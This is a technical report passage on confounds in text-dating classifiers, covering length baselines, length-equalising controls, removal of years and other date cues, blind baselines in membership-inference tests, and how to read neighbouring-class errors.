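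The gap between the two datasets may be partly due to wrong labels in the film data. The researchers also trained with various shares of deliberately wrong labels. On reversed film descriptions, ordinary training scored 0.542 with no wrong labels and 0.200 with 20% wrong. The main film result, 0.209, is close to the score with 20% wrong. On AG News, the same training scored 0.754 with no wrong labels and 0.422 with 20% wrong, and the main result, 0.756, is close to the score with none. The main film experiment therefore probably included wrong labels, and the main news experiment probably did not. With no wrong labels in either dataset, film genres still score lower, but by about 21 points instead of 55.

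Wrong labels make content less reliable but leave length as useful as before, so the classifier relies more on length. Something similar could happen in document dating, where the labels are correct but an article's content often fits two neighbouring decades about equally well.

### An estimate for the New York Times articles

Gunasekaran and colleagues published length statistics for each decade but no length-only baseline. Their statistics are detailed enough to approximate one. The last two columns below are this report's estimate, not figures from their paper.

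| Decade | Mean words | Median words | Standard deviation | Fitted *σ* | Estimated share under 80 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 51.8 | 35 | 46.5 | 0.89 | 82% |
| 1970s | 197.2 | 165 | 119.5 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 1980s | 196.0 | 164 | 152.6 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 1990s | 216.9 | 187 | 140.2 | 0.54 | 6% |
| 2000s | 302.7 | 200 | 372.7 | 0.91 | 16% |
| 2010s | 317.1 | 214 | 396.0 | 0.89 | 13% |

The paper describes length as increasing with each decade, but the median length jumps once, from 35 to 165 words, and changes little after that. Many of the 1960s texts are probably summaries or opening lines, since some of the archive's pages carried a notice that the full text was unavailable.

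The estimate assumes that lengths in each decade follow a log-normal curve, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. This is a common choice for quantities that can't be negative and include a few very large values. The centre of the bell curve is the logarithm of the median, and its width *σ* follows from the mean and the median:

*σ*² = 2 × ln(mean / median)

For the 1960s, this gives *σ*² = 2 × ln(51.8 / 35) = 0.78, so *σ* = 0.89. A cut at 80 words is (ln 80 − ln 35) / 0.89 = 0.93 widths above the centre, and 82% of a bell curve lies below that point. For the 1970s, the same cut is 1.21 widths below the centre, which leaves 11% of articles under it.

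A rule that assigns every article under 80 words to the 1960s would therefore correctly label about 82% of that decade's articles and mislabel roughly 6% to 16% of each other decade's. If all decades had equal numbers of articles, about 59% of those it assigned to the 1960s would be from that decade. The fitted curves behind these estimates are approximate, and the standard deviations they imply differ from the published ones by up to 22%. Fitting the curves to the means and standard deviations instead changes the results little, to 83% of the 1960s articles and 8% to 18% of each other decade's.

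The same curves show that length does little to distinguish the later decades from one another. The 1960s curve overlaps each of the others by 23% to 33%, while any two of the later decades overlap by at least 75%. With classes of equal size, the best possible rule based only on length would identify the right decade for about 33% of articles, compared with 17% for guessing. Without the 1960s, it would be right for about 26%, compared with 20%.

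BERT labelled 93.67% of the 1960s articles correctly. Length could explain much of that result, but little of BERT's accuracy on the other decades. The 1970s and 1980s have almost identical length curves, yet BERT correctly labelled 94.81% of the 1970s articles and 85.16% of the 1980s articles.

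## Making document lengths uniform

When a length-only baseline beats chance, researchers can equalise document lengths and test how well a classifier does without that cue. A uniform-length control is any procedure meant to stop document length from differing between classes. These controls vary in how much of the length difference they remove and how much text or how many documents they discard.

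### Cutting long texts at a cap

The simplest control is to cut every text at a maximum length. Cutting at an exact word count can leave half a sentence at the end, and since this happens only to texts that were long, the broken ending becomes a cue itself. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, avoided this when comparing human and AI-written news by cutting each text at the first full stop, question mark or exclamation mark after 150 words. With this method, lengths still vary by up to a sentence, so a class with longer sentences keeps slightly longer texts.

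The main flaw of truncation is that it cannot lengthen short documents, so it makes lengths uniform only if nearly every document reaches the cap. Gunasekaran and colleagues capped documents at the average length but don't report what it was. It would be about 214 words if every decade counted equally, whereas the median 1960s article has 35.

The third column below is an estimate from the log-normal curves introduced earlier. The last column compares the recalls that the team reported.

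| Decade | Median words | Estimated share of articles over 214 words | Change in recall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 35 | 2% | −1.8 |
| 1970s | 165 | 33% | −1.0 |
| 1980s | 164 | 33% | −2.9 |
| 1990s | 187 | 40% | −6.1 |
| 2000s | 200 | 47% | −1.6 |
| 2010s | 214 | 50% | +0.1 |

Capping articles at 214 words does not change any decade's median length. It also does not weaken the strongest length cue in the collection, the shortness of the 1960s articles. The 80-word rule for spotting them works exactly as well after truncation, because the cap never brings a longer article below 80 words. On the fitted curves, the accuracy of the best possible length-only rule falls from about 33% to about 32%, still nearly twice the accuracy of guessing.

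The experiment therefore did not test length where length was most informative, so it can't prove that length had no effect, as the paper claims it did. The drop of 1.8 points for the 1960s is also weak evidence about length, because about 98% of that decade's articles probably kept all their words. Most of the drop must come from differences between the two trained models.

### Separating length from lost content

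Truncation also deletes content, which usually leaves a classifier with less evidence. On the same curves, a 214-word cap removes about a third of all the words in the New York Times collection. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) shortened texts at sentence boundaries and found that every detector of AI writing it tested got worse as the texts got shorter.

The deleted text may also differ in kind from what remains. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that cutting training answers to a target length also removed hedges, clarifying questions and lists, so the researchers could not tell which change had affected the model. Similarly, a drop in accuracy after truncation may come from the equal lengths or from the missing text.

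A third model can separate the effect of equal lengths from the effect of lost text. It is trained and tested on documents that have lost the same total number of words but still differ in length. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of 300-word and 100-word documents, with one length for each class. Capping documents at 100 words deletes half of all the words and makes the lengths equal. Deleting the second half of every document removes just as many words but leaves documents of 150 and 50 words, so a classifier can still use length to identify the class.

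Suppose the model scores 90% on the original texts, 86% on the halved texts and 78% on the capped ones. The first drop, of 4 points, comes from having less text, and the further drop of 8 points comes from making the lengths equal. This split is approximate, because halving removes words from short documents that the cap leaves unchanged, and losing words may reduce accuracy more on short documents.

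The New York Times experiment was closer to this comparison than to a test of length, because it probably removed a lot of text while leaving the length cue nearly intact.

### The model's own input limit

Even that reading assumes that the cap changed what BERT received. Long texts are already truncated at BERT's 512-token limit, or at a lower limit if developers set one. Shehnaj and Razzaq (2026), in *Input-Length Effects on Transformer-based Misinformation Detection*, point out that most systems do this silently. For their own 512-token models, they kept the first 256 and the last 256 tokens of each long article and dropped the middle.

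Gunasekaran and colleagues don't state their token limit. They say only that they used a library built on Hugging Face's, a widely used collection of language-model software. One library that fits is Simple Transformers, which truncates long texts unless the user turns on a sliding window. Its *General Usage* page lists a default limit of 128 tokens. The page also lists a learning rate of 0.00004, a test batch of 8 and an optimiser constant of 0.00000001, all of which match settings in the New York Times study.

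The match does not identify the library, since other software may use the same values, and the team could have raised the limit anyway. The limit matters because, at 128 tokens, BERT would have received the same text with or without the 214-word cap. The drop from 82% to 80% would then be due to chance or to some unreported difference between the runs. At 512 tokens, the cap would have removed text that BERT otherwise received.

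### Fixed-size windows

A fixed window takes the same number of tokens from every document. Raihan and Zampieri used this design in their 2026 dating evaluation to make the texts comparable in length. These are macro-F1 scores for their support vector machine and for GPT-4o with five dated examples:

| Collection | Model | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese texts | Support vector machine | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
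| Portuguese texts | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| British texts | Support vector machine | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| British texts | GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| English news snippets | Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| English news snippets | GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Short windows lower scores, especially for GPT-4o, whose scores fall by 0.35 to 0.39 when the window shrinks from 100 tokens to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one exception, scoring 0.85 on the news snippets with 50 tokens and 0.74 with 100. Testing several sizes is still useful because it shows how much a result depends on the amount of text.

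A window equalises lengths only if every document fills it. The whole novels in the Portuguese collection do so easily. In a newspaper archive, researchers would have to discard the articles that are too short, or the window would only cap lengths. A window of 35 words would keep half of the 1960s New York Times articles and, on the fitted curves, at least 97% of those from every other decade. That would be a real test of length, but it would discard most of the text. It would also leave an indirect trace of length, since the first 35 words of a short summary may be nearly the whole summary, while the first 35 words of a long article are only its introduction.

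When documents come in pairs, each pair can be cut to its own length. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) does this with human texts and their AI-written counterparts. It first drops human texts that are too short, usually those under 200 words, then cuts the longer text in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Most collections supplied 500 pairs, but one had only 143 left.

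Another variant shortens texts in the longer class so that their lengths follow the same distribution as those in the shorter class. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) did this to the training texts for a Kazakh AI-text detector and also cut some texts from both classes to 40–120 words. The share of 50-word human excerpts wrongly flagged as AI-written fell from 26.9% to 13.2%, so brevity was still a cue, but a weaker one.

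### Discarding documents outside the shared range

Researchers can also select texts by length without changing them. Baillargeon and Lamontagne did this with the review collections where they had created a length difference. For Amazon reviews with 50% overlap, one class had no reviews under 60 tokens and the other had none over 125, so they kept only the reviews between those lengths. They then trained a new RoBERTa model and tested it on reviews of all lengths.

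The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column belongs to another repair, in which a language model lengthens or shortens the training texts.

| Training set | Original overlap | No repair | Documents discarded | Texts lengthened or shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80% | 87.7 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| Amazon | 50% | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.2 |
| Amazon | 25% | 60.0 | 94.7 | 69.2 |
| Amazon | 0% | 53.2 | not possible | 62.8 |
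| Yelp | 80% | 94.4 | 98.1 | 86.6 |
| Yelp | 50% | 74.6 | 97.8 | 73.9 |
| Yelp | 25% | 64.5 | 97.5 | 79.1 |
| Yelp | 0% | 56.0 | not possible | 69.0 |

Discarding documents outside the shared length range brought accuracy back to about the level of a model trained on the full, unaltered collection. This worked even at 25% overlap, where the only Amazon reviews left were 70 to 85 tokens long. With no overlap, discarding leaves nothing to train on.

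These conditions are favourable because the original Amazon training set has 3.6 million reviews, so even a narrow range of lengths can contain many of them. The researchers also used sharp cutoffs to create the artificial length difference and left the reviews between them unchanged.

In the New York Times data, the 1960s articles run from 13 to 1,314 words, and every other decade has both shorter and longer articles. Discarding articles outside this range would remove none from the 1960s and few from the other decades, so the large gap between the median lengths would remain.

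### Matching and reweighting by length

Matching reduces length differences within the shared range. The researcher sorts documents into narrow length bins and keeps equal numbers from each class in every bin. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, applied this to several scores meant to flag unusual texts. On a collection of text messages, one score separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUC of 0.919. Among messages matched for length, its AUC was 0.530, barely above chance (0.5). Another score's AUC rose from 0.528 to 0.805 after matching, so a length difference can hide a useful signal as well as produce a false one.

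Matching keeps each text whole but can discard many texts. In Saghir's main analysis, it kept 91% of the texts in a collection where the classes had similar average lengths, but 30% of the spam collection. As Saghir notes, the result then applies to texts of lengths the classes share, not to the whole collection. Pairing documents directly can lose fewer texts. *Detecting the Machine* accepts length differences of up to 20% within a pair, and lost about 1% of one collection and 5% of another. But if the AI answer is usually the longer of the two, this tolerance leaves part of the length cue in place.

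Matching documents closely by length does not remove other cues. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal vectors to tell test questions from ordinary user requests. The test questions were longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova matched the two groups across 30 length bins. Devbunova then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in the format of test questions. The classifier labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, which shows that it relied on format.

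Reweighting keeps all the documents and changes how much each one counts in training. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) uses weights of this kind to break the link between a cue and the label. For length, a common form is

weight = P(bin) / P(bin | class)

P(bin) is the share of all documents that fall in the length bin, and P(bin | class) is the share of the class's documents that do. An estimated 82% of New York Times articles from the 1960s have fewer than 80 words, compared with about 23% of its articles from all six decades. With just two bins, split at 80 words, a short 1960s article would get a weight of 0.23 / 0.82 = 0.28 and a longer one 0.77 / 0.18 = 4.3, so each longer article would count about fifteen times as much as a short one.

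Results then depend heavily on a few documents. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) warns that estimates based on such weights vary a lot when the classes overlap little. In this example, the weighted 1960s articles would provide about as much statistical information as 30% as many equally weighted articles.

### Scoring within length bands

It takes less work to leave the training data unchanged and report scores separately for short, medium and long texts. Shehnaj and Razzaq did this for fake-news classifiers. The median macro-F1 across their models was 0.838 for texts of up to 145 tokens, 0.948 for those of 146 to 387, and 0.975 for longer ones. Length may not be the cause of the rise, because the bands contain different material. One of their four sources consists almost entirely of short political claims.

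This method shows where a classifier succeeds, but it does not stop the classifier from learning to use length. Length can also inflate the score within a band. By the earlier estimate, a model that assigned every New York Times article under 80 words to the 1960s would be right about 59% of the time. Each band therefore needs its own baseline, such as the share of its largest class.

### Changing lengths with a language model

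Truncation can't lengthen a short text, so Baillargeon and Lamontagne used RoBERTa to add words. They inserted blanks at random into reviews from the shorter class, about 15 per 100 tokens on average, and used the model to fill them in. To shorten reviews from the longer class, they replaced pairs of neighbouring words with single blanks and filled those the same way.

The gains were smaller and less consistent than those from discarding. At 50% overlap, accuracy on Amazon rose from 70.3% to 77.2%. Accuracy on Yelp fell from 74.6% to 73.9% at 50% overlap and from 94.4% to 86.6% at 80% overlap. The method helped at 0% overlap, where discarding is impossible. Every figure comes from a single training run.

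The gains were modest partly because the edits were small. In the 50% Amazon set, they raised the overlap only to 65%. An extra 15% would add about five words to the median 1960s newspaper article, which is about 130 words shorter than its 1970s counterpart. The edits may also create a new shortcut, because one class contains inserted words and the other contains compressed phrases.

Current language models could easily expand 35 words to 200, but they would invent most of the result. This is a serious problem for document dating, because the added sentences would carry the style and knowledge of a recent model instead of the 1960s. Rewriting can also make unrequested changes. In *RATE* (2024), a study of the models that score chatbot answers, a rewriter told to change one feature of a text also corrected its typing errors. The researchers therefore rewrote each text twice, changing the feature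 and then changing it back, and compared the two rewrites so that both versions carried the rewriter's habits.

### Checking that the control worked

The check is to run the length-only baseline again on the controlled texts. If the control worked, the baseline should score no better than chance. Saghir reports this for comments matched by length, where length alone had an AUC of 0.498 in one set and 0.501 in another. A short version of the procedure is:

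1. Apply the control and the model's input limit, then count the tokens that the model actually receives.
2. Train the length-only baseline on the controlled training texts and score it on the controlled test texts. Allow it several cut-offs, because truncation leaves many documents at exactly the cap, and their share may differ between classes.
3. Compare the score with chance, which is 17% accuracy for six classes of equal size. For unequal classes, shuffle the training labels many times and retrain the baseline each time to see what range of scores luck produces.
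4. If the baseline still beats chance, use a lower cap or narrower bins and repeat the check. Record how many documents and words each class has left.

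## Removing years and other date cues

A document can reveal its date in many ways at once. A newspaper article may carry a printed publication date, mention specific years, refer to "last Tuesday" and name a president. Removing one of these cues leaves the others in place, so the result of a date ablation depends on which cues the researcher removed.

### From printed dates to implied ones

Date cues fall into roughly five layers, from the most explicit to the least:

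| Layer | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed publication date | "December 3, 1997" above an article | A search pattern for the publisher's format |
| Four-digit years | "the 1988 season" | A search pattern for four digits |
| Other calendar expressions | "the '90s", "Nov. 22", "last Tuesday" | Many patterns, or a program that tags dates |
| Years in citations, links and file data | "/2014/05/" in a web link | A separate pattern for each format |
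| Names and events | "Soviet officials" | No complete list exists |

The cues in the third layer range from phrases that name a decade, such as "the '90s", to months, which alone don't indicate one. A weekday with a date, such as "Tuesday, Nov. 22", rules out most years, but all six decades in the New York Times collection include a year that fits, so it hardly helps a classifier that chooses between decades.

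Gunasekaran and colleagues removed the first layer before any experiment and the second for their ablation. Kumar and colleagues tried to remove the third as well. Both teams left names and events in the text.

### What a search pattern catches

The usual tool for finding explicit dates is a regular expression, a search pattern that describes the shape of a piece of text instead of its exact characters. For years from 1800 to 2099, one might write:

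`\b(18|19|20)\d\d\b`

`\d` stands for any digit and `\b` for the edge of a word, so the pattern matches 18, 19 or 20 followed by two more digits, with no letter or digit touching either end. It matches "1968" and the "1967" in "1967-68", but not "'68" or "nineteen sixty-eight". It also misses "1990s", because the "s" touches the last digit. Without the final `\b`, it would match the "1990" in "1990s" but leave the "s" behind, and it would delete the first four digits of longer numbers such as 195000.

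The pattern also deletes numbers that aren't years, such as the size of a crowd of 2000, the house number in "1850 Broadway" and the title of Orwell's *1984*. Chambers accepted some errors of this kind by counting any four-digit number from 1900 to 2100 as a year.

The pattern that Gunasekaran and colleagues used to remove printed publication dates matched only dates with a month, a day and a year, so it left "Nov. 22" in the correction to Grayson Kirk's obituary.

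A named-entity recogniser, a program trained to mark names, places, dates and the like, can find expressions that nobody wrote a pattern for. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), a study of hiding personal details from chatbots, tested four general recognisers on 10,000 documents. On their own, they found between 84.9% and 98.1% of the dates. With pattern rules added, all four found at least 99.8%. The documents came from a test set for personal information, where dates probably have tidier formats than in newspaper prose, so the same methods may miss more dates in newspaper articles. Reading a sample of the cleaned articles is an easy way to find what was missed.

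Kumar and colleagues' tagger missed some dates, so they also deleted all the remaining numbers. This is thorough, but it removes prices, ages and populations as well. A price can be good evidence of a text's age, though few people would call it a date.

### Deleting, masking and replacing

Once a program has found a year, the researcher has to decide what to put in its place. In the Kirk correction, the missing year is 1968, when the Columbia student protests took place. The table shows what the sentence looks like under three treatments:

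| Treatment | Text | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | student protesters in 1968, misstated his role | The year |
| Deletion | student protesters in , misstated his role | A gap where the year was |
| Masking | student protesters in YEAR, misstated his role | A sign that a year was there |
| Replacement | student protesters in an earlier decade, misstated his role | A vague reference to time |

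Deleting the year is the simplest method, but it can leave "in" directly before a comma. This sequence is rare in English, so it shows that a year stood there. Suppose 20% of the articles from one decade mention a year and 60% of those from another do. After deletion, such gaps will be about three times as common in the second decade, and a classifier trained on the edited articles can learn to use them. BERT could detect the gap because it receives "in" and the comma as neighbouring tokens, but naive Bayes could not because it ignores word order.

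Masking replaces every year with the same marker, which keeps the sentence grammatical but makes it easier to see that a year was removed. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a project that trains models on text without names, numbers its placeholders within each document so that a reader can tell when a name recurs. Numbered placeholders for years would likewise show which mentions refer to the same year.

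The words around a masked year also carry information. Chambers trained a second classifier on sentences in which the word YEAR replaced the actual year, and it learned to judge whether that year fell before, during or after the year of publication.

Replacement swaps the year for ordinary words. *GSM-Agent* (2025), a test of how AI agents reason, uses a language model to replace specific timestamps with generic time references, with instructions to keep the temporal relationships. The result reads naturally, but the method is risky in a dating study. The rewriter has to know or guess when the article appeared to write "in an earlier decade", and "three decades earlier" would give the classifier a strong hint about the correct label. *Veil-Then-Reveal* shifts every date in a document by the same number of days. This preserves the order and spacing of the dates but gives the classifier false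 ones, so it is a different kind of test.

All three treatments can also remove meaning. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) makes this point about hiding company names in financial texts, using the example of a firm that announces 10,000 layoffs. Without the firm's name, a reader can't tell whether that is a small part of its staff or most of it. Similarly, "the highest price since 1973" is much less informative without the year.

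For a retraining ablation, masking is usually the easiest choice to defend because the researcher can count the markers that replace the dates. A cue-only baseline trained only on the number of markers in each article can test whether that number predicts the decade. If it does, part of the classifier's remaining accuracy may come from the number of markers.

### Years as evidence of a document's age

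Chambers made the main case for keeping years, arguing that dating a document differs from sorting articles by topic because texts often discuss the periods that the classifier is trying to identify. In the planetarium article, Chambers considered the clause with "until February 2000" more valuable than the rest of the text.

Kumar and colleagues are the natural opponents, but they deleted dates for practical reasons and wrote that explicit dates "would only strengthen" their predictions.

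Their results on Wikipedia biographies do give a reason to remove dates, though. The task was to predict the midpoint of a person's life, for people who lived between 3800 BC and 2010. A simple rule returned the year halfway between the first two dates in the biography. Its median error was zero, because more than half of the biographies open with the dates of birth and death, but its mean error was 307 years, because it failed completely on many of the others. With dates and numbers deleted, the best models had a median error of about 22 years and a mean error of about 37. Always answering 1915 would give a median error of 38.5 years and a mean error of 81. A model trained with the dates in place would have gained little from learning anything else, and would probably have done poorly on biographies that lacked them.

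Whether a year counts as a shortcut depends mainly on the classifier's purpose. But a classifier can also use legitimate evidence incorrectly.

A text that mentions a year was usually written in that year or later. The exceptions are texts that refer to future years, such as forecasts and plans, and the rule is useful only if these are rare.

Chambers's figures allow an estimate, after a correction. The paper counts about 1.5 million year mentions in New York Times articles and states that the vast majority refer to the future. The labels in that count appear to be swapped. Chambers's classifier correctly labelled 98% of the years that fell before publication, 57% of those in the same year and 81% of those after it, and its overall accuracy was 92.2%. If 80% of the mentions were before publication, 9% in the same year and 11% after, those rates give:

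0.795 × 0.98 + 0.093 × 0.57 + 0.111 × 0.81 = 0.922

With the labels as printed, overall accuracy would have been about 81%. Roughly nine in ten mentions refer to the year of publication or an earlier one.

BERT placed the baseball reminiscence in the 1980s, but the writer is remembering being 13 at the end of the 1988 season. The year rules out the 1960s and 1970s and leaves four decades open, and the rest of the sentence points to a much later date. If "1988" contributed to the error, the classifier treated it as the date of the article instead of the earliest possible date. Chambers's second classifier was meant to prevent this mistake.

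That classifier helped only with articles that mentioned a year, which were about 60% of the total. The combined system dated 57.7% of these correctly, compared with 53.4% of all articles. These figures imply an accuracy of about 47% on articles that mentioned no year, where guessing would get 10%. Most of the system's ability to date an article therefore did not depend on a written year.

### Removing years from the New York Times articles

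When Gunasekaran and colleagues removed years from the text, accuracy fell from 63% to 61% for Naive Bayes and from 82% to about 79% for BERT, which is consistent with this pattern. Naive Bayes is the weaker model, but its result has one advantage because it can't exploit the gaps left by the deleted years, whereas BERT might have recovered some accuracy from them.

If a year mostly sets a lower limit, removing years should do more harm in later decades. A mention of 1965 rules out none of the six decades, while a mention of 2014 rules out all but the last. The changes in BERT's recall mostly follow that pattern:

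| Decade | Decades left open by a year from it | Change in recall without years, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 6 | −0.6 |
| 1970s | 5 | −0.6 |
| 1980s | 4 | −2.0 |
| 1990s | 3 | −3.0 |
| 2000s | 2 | −1.6 |
| 2010s | 1 | −4.1 |

The 2000s don't fit the pattern, but with a single training run per condition, it's hard to say whether that needs an explanation. Article length also helps explain why the 1960s are at the bottom of the range, since a typical article from that decade is 35 words long and has little room for a year.

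The overall drop is also an average that includes articles with no year to remove. Gunasekaran and colleagues don't report how many articles contained a year. If 60% did, as in Chambers's collection, and the rest were unaffected, a 3-point drop overall would mean a 5-point drop among the articles with years. Separate scores for articles with and without years would have shown the effect on each group.

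Most importantly, the test covered only four-digit years. The classifier still received months, names, events, and any decades, such as "the '90s", that the pattern missed. The sample article still shows that an obituary of Kirk appeared on a Nov. 22, so anyone who knows when Kirk died can work out the year. Other words can make up for the missing years, so the original model may have used the years even if removing them causes only a small drop in performance.

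### Date rules in membership tests

The clearest evidence of how much date information survives comes from research on membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular text was in a language model's training data. Researchers evaluate these attacks on texts from the training data (members) and texts outside it (non-members). They often use older texts as members and texts written after the model's training ended as non-members. An attack can then score well by telling old texts from new ones, without detecting anything about the model.

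Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this with "blind" rules that don't use the model. In WikiMIA, a widely used test set, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. The first rule extracted all dates from a text with simple regular expressions and classified the text as a member if the latest date was before 2023. This again uses the latest date as a lower limit on when the text was written, although the paper mistakenly calls it an upper bound. The rule can fail when a new text mentions only old dates.

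The rule found 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. The best published attack, which did use the model, found 43.2% at the same false positive rate. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order, found 94.7%.

In another test, the members were research papers posted to the preprint site arXiv before March 2023, and the non-members were papers from that month. The papers' source files contain citation commands, which often include the year of the cited work. Das and colleagues called a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule found 10.6% of the members with no false alarms. The best attack found 5.9% with 1% false alarms, so the rule found 1.8 times as many, a little less than the paper's "over twice". Deleting years only from the visible text of these papers would have left this cue in place.

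The bag-of-words result doesn't measure what is left without dates, because years were among the words that the classifier could use. Two of the other cases are better evidence on that point:

- **A gap of one month.** In a stricter version of the test, the members were papers from February 2023 and the non-members were from March. "GPT-4" and "iccvfinalcopy" were about 25 times as common in the March papers, because OpenAI released GPT-4 that month and a large conference had its deadline. A rule based on single words that favoured February found 2.7% of members with 1% false alarms. The best attack found 2.5%, so the difference is negligible, but both beat the 1% that guessing would give.
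- **Books from the same period.** Both groups of books came from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and first appeared between 1850 and 1910. The library had added the members to its site before February 2019 and the non-members later. In between, it changed the format of the preface that it puts in front of each book, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". A rule based on short strings found 55.1% of the members with 1% false alarms, compared with 18.8% for the best attack. Without the preface, the text of the books still allowed 16.6%.

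In the second case, the books had been matched by publication date, but a difference connected with time remained. Removing dates from a document still leaves clues to its age, because vocabulary, subjects and file formats also change over time.

Newer test sets have only partly solved the problem. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) repeated the blind test on several of them, using a simple classifier, again with no access to the model. On WikiMIA-24, an updated version of WikiMIA, the classifier reached an AUC of 99.9% (50% is chance), compared with 99.8% for the best attack. On WikiMIA-hard, the classifier reached 57.7% and the best attack reached 64.0%. WikiMIA-hard is much closer to a fair test, though the blind score is still somewhat above chance.

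A different remedy is to compare only texts of the same age and type, much as one can match documents by length. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, did this with 429 statements and minutes from the US Federal Reserve. They searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for exact 14-word passages from each document, then checked whether a standard membership score was higher for the documents they had found. Across the collection, the score mostly separated statements from minutes, with an AUC of 0.83. Among documents of the same type and year, its AUC for separating documents found in the training data from the rest was 0.54, not distinguishable from chance. The score reflected era and document type instead of membership.

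### Entity neutering

Most removal methods have no way of telling whether they have removed enough. Entity neutering includes a check. Finance researchers developed it because a language model that recognises a company in an old news story may remember what its shares did next. The abstract of a talk by William Mullins at the Universidad de Chile describes the procedure:

1. A language model masks the terms that identify the company.
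2. It paraphrases the text.
3. An independent model tries to name the company.
4. If it succeeds, the first model masks and paraphrases again.

The researchers applied this to more than 500,000 financial news articles, after which ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. For the articles that the models couldn't identify, the sentiment they extracted from the original and neutered text agreed more than 90% of the time, so the neutering preserved most of the tone.

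The check matters because simple masking often fails. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* that commercial models could still identify 62% to 74% of the companies in masked news, against a baseline of 28%.

Entity neutering was designed to hide companies, not dates, and the independent model is only asked for the company. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured what this leaves behind. They used the approach on the opening statements of company earnings calls from 2006 to 2023, masking names, places, numbers and dates, and asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for the company, quarter and year:

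| Companies | Correct company | Correct year |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% |
| Large | 66% | 45% |
| Medium | 41% | 40% |
| Small | 31% | 33% |

Guessing at random among 18 years would be right about 6% of the time. In one statement by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, every date was replaced with "time_x", yet the model correctly dated it to the first quarter of 2018. The text still mentioned a change in the tax laws, and the United States had cut its corporate tax rate in January 2018.

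Masking hides identifying information better in short texts than in long ones. GPT-4o named the company 7.5% of the time when given a single masked headline about one of the largest companies, compared with 56% when given a month of headlines together. The success of the original check on news articles may therefore not carry over to long documents.

Some of the date information is in the model's memory, not just in the text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also gave GPT-4o sets of about nine undated front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal. It named the right year for 98.5% of the sets from before its training data ended and for 28.8% of the later ones. They attribute the difference to memorisation, though some of it may arise because a model is unlikely to answer with a year that rarely appears in its training data. Still, the 98.5% figure shows that undated headlines can identify the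 year almost as well as dated ones, at least for a model whose training data covers the events.

Passing the check is also weaker evidence than failing it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that if a model names the company, the text must still contain clues, but if it doesn't, it may only have missed them. A stronger model or a different question might still identify the company.

One could adapt the procedure to dates by having the independent model predict the decade and repeating the edits until its predictions are no better than chance. That would suit a study in which time is only a nuisance, such as a membership test. It would defeat the purpose of document dating, because a classifier has nothing to learn from a text whose decade no model can predict. A narrower check works better for dating, in which the independent model lists any remaining explicit dates, including decades, abbreviated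 years and years in links, and the researcher repeats the removal until the list is empty. This deliberately leaves names and events in the text, and the study can state that its result applies only to explicit dates.

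## Reading the confusion matrix of neighbouring classes

Besides running the two ablations, Gunasekaran and colleagues looked at the classifier's errors. They found that most wrong predictions were for decades near the correct one, and inferred that each decade has its own nouns, writing style and content.

Decades have an order, and if language and news change gradually, an article from 1994 has more in common with one from 1986 than with one from 1963. A classifier that has learned those changes should therefore mistake the 1990s for the 1980s more often than for the 1960s. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reason the same way in *Measuring Cross-Cultural Style Diffusion Through Era Classification* about networks that date American chart songs from their sound. They find that wrong predictions cluster near the diagonal of the confusion matrix and conclude that the networks capture "a meaningful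 temporal gradient". *Breaking the Code* (2025), a study of the Eurovision Song Contest, describes the same pattern as reassuring. How reassuring it is depends on how many neighbouring errors chance alone or a shortcut would produce.

### The chance level

Suppose a classifier that chooses among six decades spreads its errors evenly over the five wrong ones. The four inner decades have two neighbours each, so 40% of the errors on their articles will land in a neighbouring decade by chance. The 1960s and the 2010s have only one neighbour each, so their share is 20%. If every decade has the same number of errors, the overall share is one third.

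BERT made most of its errors on the inner decades, which have two neighbours each. If every decade had the same number of test articles, the published recalls would put 84% of the errors there, which raises the share expected to fall in a neighbouring decade by chance to 37%. The paper's text gives no percentage for neighbouring errors, but "mostly" presumably means more than half, so BERT's tendency to confuse neighbouring decades is probably real.

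### Measures that take account of distance

Accuracy and macro-F1 ignore the order of the classes. In the macro-F1 scores that Raihan and Zampieri report, labelling a nineteenth-century text as sixteenth-century costs no more than labelling it as eighteenth-century. Three other measures do take distance into account, and *MetaPersona* (2026), which predicts people's answers on five-point survey scales, uses all of them:

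- **Accuracy within one class** is the share of documents that the classifier puts in the right class or a neighbouring one.
- **Mean absolute error** is the average number of classes between the prediction and the truth, counting correct answers as zero.
- **Quadratic weighted kappa** squares each distance, so that large errors count for much more, and compares the total with what chance would give.

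Here is an invented matrix for 80 articles:

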